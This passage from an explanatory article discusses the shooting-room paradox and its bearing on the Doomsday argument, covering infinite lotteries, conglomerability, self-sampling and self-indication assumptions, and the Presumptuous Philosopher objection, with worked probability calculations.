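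Bartha also answers a puzzle from the philosopher John Norton. In an infinite lottery, the odd-numbered tickets should have a total probability of one half, and tickets 1, 5, 9 and so on should have a total of one quarter. But we can relabel the tickets so that 1, 5, 9 and so on receive all the odd numbers, which seems to make a half equal to a quarter. Bartha replies that the probabilities depend on the order of the tickets, so not every relabelling preserves them. This dependence is not a serious problem in the shooting room, where the executioner calls people in a definite order.

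However, the 2004 paper does not fully rescue the 1999 solution. Bartha shows that if every event on a countable list of mutually exclusive events has a probability relative to a given event, and the event that one of them happens does too, then the individual probabilities must sum to the probability that one of them happens. Otherwise a Dutch book is possible. The 1999 figures break this rule because, given G, each exact length has probability zero while a finite game has probability 5/162. One could leave the probabilities of the exact lengths undefined, but George would still lose 97 cents on his ticket.

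Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, also defended de Finetti, but gave up more to do so. He rejected conditionalisation as a general rule. Under conditionalisation, when you learn B, your new credence in A should be your old P(A|B). Bartha and Hitchcock could hardly reject it too, since they use it to work out what George and Tracy should believe.

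In his 2024 paper, published after his death, Howson called that a "strategy of despair" and rejected the lottery instead. His main example comes from the mathematician Lester Dubins. A screen will show a whole number, and you are 50% confident that it comes from a de Finetti lottery. Otherwise it comes from a source that gives 1, 2, 3 and so on the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every number has a positive probability under the second source but zero probability under the lottery. So you know in advance that, whatever number appears, you will become certain it did not come from the lottery.

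To prevent this, Howson proposes that if every claim on a countable list has probability 1, then the claim that they are all true also has probability 1. This rules out the lottery, because "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on would each have probability 1, but they can't all be true, since one ticket must win. It rules out an equal-chance draft with real-valued probabilities for the same reason.

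A defender of the lottery can ask why the rule should apply only to countable lists. A dart has probability 1 of missing each point on the board, but it must hit one of them. Howson exempts uncountable lists because otherwise continuous distributions would be impossible. In *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2024) discuss the related complaint that the reasons for countable additivity also apply to uncountable lists. In *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, DiBella argues that fair countable lotteries are no more problematic than continuous uniform distributions. If that is right, a failure of conglomerability does not by itself refute equal chances. But this would still give George no reason to think that fair dice have only a 1 in 350 chance of a double six on the next roll.

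## What the shooting room shows about the Doomsday argument

The usual form of the Doomsday argument comes from Leslie and the physicist Brandon Carter, and it compares possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live. In *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, McCutcheon sets out a typical version with two totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion, which start out equally likely. You then learn that you are among the first 200 billion humans. If the total is 200 billion, this was certain. If it is 200 trillion, only one human in a thousand comes so early. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, puts your new credence in the smaller total at

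(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/1000) = 1000/1001, or about 99.9%.

This calculation treats you as a random sample from all the humans who will ever live. Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, calls this the self-sampling assumption and points out that it determines only how much to revise our estimate of the risk. In this example, the revision multiplies the odds of early extinction by 1,000, so an initial estimate of 5% rises to 98%, and one of 0.1% rises to about 50%.

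The shooting room reproduces this reasoning with dice. A random player is probably in the final group, just as a random human would probably be in the final generation if the population grew as fast. Real growth has been much slower. Olum (2000) estimates in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that about 10% of all the humans born so far are alive today. If each new group in the shooting room made up a tenth of the total, the conflicting probabilities would be 1/36 and 1/10, which is a milder conflict than in the original.

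### Deterministic dice

Leslie thought that a player's credence should depend on whether the dice are deterministic. If they are truly random, the player can rely on the 1/36 chance. In the "fully deterministic" case, as Bartha and Hitchcock quote him, "you must expect disaster", because over 90% of the people who are ever in that position meet disaster. He applied the same reasoning to human extinction. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), he allows that the Doomsday argument may hold only in a weakened form, since the world is probably indeterministic.

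Bartha and Hitchcock reply in a note that Leslie seems to reason from "the dice are deterministic" to "the game is determined to end". They agree that George should be 90% confident of dying if he believes that the game will end. But determinism implies only that the outcome is already fixed, and that outcome could be an endless run of rolls without a double six.

The logical point is right, but the reply works only if George has a reason to take seriously the possibility that the game never ends. Their equal-chances solution gives him one, because it makes an endless game about 97% probable given that he is called. Someone who rejects that solution can still disagree with Leslie, since with a countably additive prior George's credence that he will be shot is 1/36 even if he is sure that the game will end.

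Olum objects to any role for determinism. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin toss that decides how many people to create comes up both heads and tails, and both sets of people exist. Defenders of the Doomsday argument agree that the argument fails in that case. So the danger we face would depend on which interpretation is correct, although the interpretations agree about the physical processes that might kill us.

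He also suggests why Leslie might have needed determinism. An experimenter must fill the first ten rooms before a coin toss, and will fill 990 more only if it lands tails. She cannot give you an equal chance of being in each room used unless she can foresee the toss, which is perhaps possible in a deterministic world.

### The rigged draft

Both of Bartha and Hitchcock's solutions assume that the draft numbers are independent of the dice, which is false if the executioner has that kind of foresight. In another note, they imagine that he has rolled the dice in advance and rigs the draft so that George is certain to play. They call this version "particularly relevant" to the Doomsday argument.

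Suppose, for example, that he sees that the first double six will come in round n, and gives George a random number from 1 to 10^(n−1). George then enters the room. Compared with a game that ends in his round, a game that ends one round later is 35/36 times as probable, and since it has ten times as many players, it is a tenth as likely to have put him in his particular place. Each further round multiplies the weight by another 35/360. His credence that the coming result is a double six should therefore be

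1 / (1 + 35/360 + (35/360)² + …) = 325/360, or about 90.3%.

The probability that George is shot is the same whichever round he is in, so it does not change if he learns the round or when Tracy hears that the game has ended. George cannot use the 1/36 chance of a double six instead, because his presence in the room is evidence about how the dice fell. In this case Leslie's pessimism is correct, and there is no paradox.

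The executioner can guarantee a place to only one person, because one game in 36 has a single player. Olum makes a similar point with two experiments. In both, a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand go into numbered rooms. If the experimenter picks all of them at random from a large pool, being picked should make you 99% confident that she filled a thousand rooms. Finding that you are in one of the first ten should then bring you back to 50%. If she instead promised you a place in advance, being picked is no evidence of how many rooms she filled, and finding that you are in one of the first ten should make you 99% confident that she filled only ten. But she can promise places to at most ten people, because she may fill only ten rooms.

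The Doomsday argument resembles the experiment with the promise. It assumes that you would exist whether the total number of humans is small or large, and leaves open only your position among them. Olum thinks the real world is more like the random draw, because nothing guaranteed that you in particular would exist. If he is right, the Doomsday argument would work only if your existence had been guaranteed.

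### Waiting until the game is over

In *A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday* (1997), William Eckhardt replaced the executions with $100 bets against double six. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* quotes his conclusion that "you should not consider yourself random until the game series is over". Before the roll, a player has only about a 3% chance of belonging to the 90% who lose. Human history is not over, so under this rule we could not treat ourselves as random humans at all.

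McCutcheon objects that Eckhardt's player violates Reflection, because she can foresee the jump in her credence. The rigged draft gives another reason to doubt Eckhardt's account, since the executioner makes George a random player while the game is still going on. How a player came to be in the room seems to matter more than whether the last roll has taken place.

### When the risk is unknown

In a 1996 mailing-list post, *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that a player who knows the rules should expect a 1/36 chance of a double six. He concluded from the case that a person could know things that would make the Doomsday argument irrelevant. He called Leslie's appeal to indeterminism "sloppy thinking". But he granted that the Doomsday argument might have some force for us, because we do not know our true risk.

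Hanson then changed the game so that the players do not know their risk either. The game ends either on a double six only, with a chance of 1/36 per roll, or on any double, with a chance of 1/6, and the two rules are equally likely. By Doomsday reasoning, a player's risk should be much nearer to 1/6. Hanson suspected that it should be nearer to 1/36 for a player who cannot see how many others are in the room, and that the bias Leslie expects would appear only if the player could count them. He asked his readers to work out the details.

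The truncated game makes this possible. For example, it could have a limit of 100 rounds, a population just large enough to fill them, and equal chances for everyone.

- Before the draft, George puts the chance that a given roll ends the game at the average of 1/36 and 1/6, which is 9.7%.
- The executioner then calls him. Games under the safer rule tend to last longer and use far more people, so George is about four million times as likely to be called under it. His estimate falls to almost exactly 1/36, or 2.8%.
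- He counts 900 people in the room, which tells him that this is round four. He was equally likely to belong to the fourth group under either rule, so the only remaining evidence is that three rolls have failed to end the game. This is (7/6)³, or about 1.6, times as probable under the safer rule. His estimate rises to 8.1%.

Hanson's suspicions were correct, but the upward shift does not help Leslie much. Counting the players nearly triples George's estimate only because it undoes most of the effect of being called. His final estimate is slightly lower than his original one, since three harmless rolls are ordinary evidence that the game is fairly safe.

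### Two shifts that cancel

In *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999), a companion to the shooting-room paper, Bartha and Hitchcock find the same pair of shifts in the Doomsday argument. They accept the argument in part, which they say separates them from critics such as Eckhardt. Given that we exist, the fact that we exist now favours early doom. But the fact that we exist at all favours late doom, and in simple cases the two effects cancel.

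Suppose there is a fixed stock of possible people, any of whom could have been born, like the population waiting for the executioner's call. A history with 200 trillion humans includes a thousand times as many of them as a history with 200 billion, so you are a thousand times as likely to exist in the longer history.

| What you have taken into account | Odds of 200 billion against 200 trillion | Credence in 200 billion |
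|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence about the risks | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| You exist | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% |
| You are among the first 200 billion | 1 : 1 | 50% |

The Doomsday argument leaves out the middle row, so it goes straight from odds of 1:1 to 1,000:1. The cancellation works for any starting odds, so if you began with a 5% credence in early extinction, you would still have 5% at the end.

The middle row runs into what philosophers call the problem of old evidence, which is that something you already know for certain cannot raise the probability of anything. Nobody ever had credences about human extinction before learning of their own existence. Bartha and Hitchcock use a hypothetical approach, asking what your credences would be if you did not already have the evidence. George doesn't need this approach, because he can remember a time before the executioner called him.

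They add that more complex cases "suggest a move" from countably additive probabilities to nonstandard ones. Bradley and Fitelson (2003), in *Monty Hall, Doomsday and confirmation*, note that the companion paper treats a case with no finite limit on the population. The simple calculation can break down there because weighting each possible total by its size works only if the expected total is finite, and in the original shooting room it is infinite. Nonstandard probabilities offer a way around this, but in the shooting room they still led to trouble with Reflection and the next roll of the dice, and it is hard to see why they should do better here.

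The shift towards early doom needs only weak assumptions. Bradley and Fitelson consider a universe that will have one, two or three people in all, where you learn that you are the second. If the three totals start out equally likely and you are equally likely to have any of the available birth ranks, your credence should be 3/5 in a total of two and 2/5 in a total of three. But they need neither assumption to show that your rank favours the smaller total, only that any particular rank becomes less probable as the total increases. They mention that the philosopher Elliott Sober disputes even this weaker assumption.

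Their result assumes that you exist, so it does not undermine the cancellation. If you instead count your existence as part of the evidence, with the same fixed stock of possible people, then finding that you are the second person favours neither a universe of two people nor a universe of three. Each universe has exactly one second person, so you are equally likely to be that person in either.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

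The middle row relies on the self-indication assumption, the principle that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. The philosopher Dennis Dieks used a similar principle against the Doomsday argument in 1992, and Bostrom thinks Bartha and Hitchcock found the objection independently.

Olum argues for the principle partly by describing what happens without it. Suppose that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten billion people if it lands tails, and some smaller number N if it lands heads. With self-indication, your credence in heads falls smoothly towards zero as N does. Without it, your credence stays at 1/2 for every N down to one, then drops to zero when N is zero. In another case, a gambler with fair dice plans to spend any winnings on space colonies. Doomsday reasoning implies that her chance of winning is lower than the normal odds, because a win would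 lead to a vast future population and make her exceptionally early in history.

Bostrom agrees that the two shifts cancel, but sees little other reason to accept self-indication. His best-known objection is the case of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two that seem equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other that it contains a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory is already about a trillion times as likely as the first.

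According to Bostrom, the Doomsday argument cannot correct this bias because we do not know our birth rank among all observers in the universe. We know roughly how many humans came before us, but not how many aliens did.

Bostrom accepts the cancellation in some cases. Suppose we knew that the universe contains a million civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each. Most observers would then live in large civilisations, so being an observer would favour our being in a large one, and an early rank would cancel this exactly. Bostrom accepts this result without self-indication because all of these observers exist. He and Olum disagree about whether to treat merely possible people the same way.

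Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the two theories were equally likely before anyone considered the number of observers, but he adds that perhaps they should not have been. If a stranger asks for a dollar today and promises you ten million tomorrow, you will probably refuse, which suggests that you find a promise less credible the more it offers. One might likewise lower a theory's prior in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, reply that Olum's defence fails, but they do not conclude that the Doomsday argument is sound, and they think one can consistently reject both.

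The philosopher Bradley Monton tried to keep self-indication and reject the presumptuous philosopher. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, points out that any sufficiently specific fact about yourself can replace a birth rank in the argument. His example is being alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, during a certain minute of April 2002. If the same number of people fit that description whether the total number of observers is larger or smaller, a random observer is less likely to fit it when the total is larger. So even people who don't know their birth rank can make the shift towards fewer observers, which returns the physicists' probability to 50%. In an earlier draft, Monton (2001) concluded that Bartha and Hitchcock's reply to the Doomsday argument was "unrefuted". In the later version, he says the same of "Dieks's reply", a label that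 covers theirs too.

Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, answers that Monton's example tacitly assumes knowledge of birth rank, and that his argument depends on this knowledge. Extending the example from human history to cosmology also raises a problem. Two hypotheses about when humanity will die out can easily agree about who was alive in April 2002. But if one universe is a trillion times larger than another and has similar contents, it should also contain about a trillion times as many people who fit any given description. The description would then be no rarer among observers in the larger universe, and the shift Monton needs would disappear. He can avoid this only by assuming that the two theories agree about the number of observers in our region, and it is not obvious that we can pick out that region without already knowing where we are.

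### Known chances and unknown theories

McCutcheon proposes a position between Leslie's and Olum's, which he finds in Carter's published work, although Carter never published on the Doomsday argument. Carter used this kind of reasoning to compare scientific theories and did not favour a theory merely because it predicted more observers. On McCutcheon's reading, we should treat chance events differently from theories. If a known theory gives some species a short history and others a long one, we should expect to find ourselves in a long one until we learn how early we are.

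Let x be the share of humanlike species that die out early, at 200 billion members, while the rest reach 200 trillion. Each possible value of x counts as a separate theory. According to such a theory, the proportion of all observers who are among the first 200 billion of their species is

1/(1000 − 999x).

Learning that you are one of these early observers therefore favours theories on which x is high. How far this raises your credence in early extinction depends on how uncertain you were about x. The starting credence is 50% in each case below.

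| Initial view of x | Credence in early extinction after learning your rank |
|---|---|
| Certainly 1/2 | 50% |
| Probably near 1/2 | 66% |
| Any value equally likely | 86% |
| Probably near 0 or 1 | 97% |
| Certainly 0 or 1, but unknown which | 99.9% |

The last row shows the usual Doomsday argument. The shooting room belongs with the first row, because George knows the theory that governs his game and is uncertain only about the dice. This supports Hanson's judgement that the argument fails if the risk is known but may hold if it is unknown. We know much less about extinction than George knows about double sixes. McCutcheon suspects that Carter would have chosen an initial view like the one in the fourth row.

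Someone who accepts self-indication for theories as well as for chance events would also multiply each theory's weight by 1000 − 999x, which is how the expected number of observers varies with x. The two factors cancel, and every row returns to 50%, but this person must then agree with the presumptuous philosopher.
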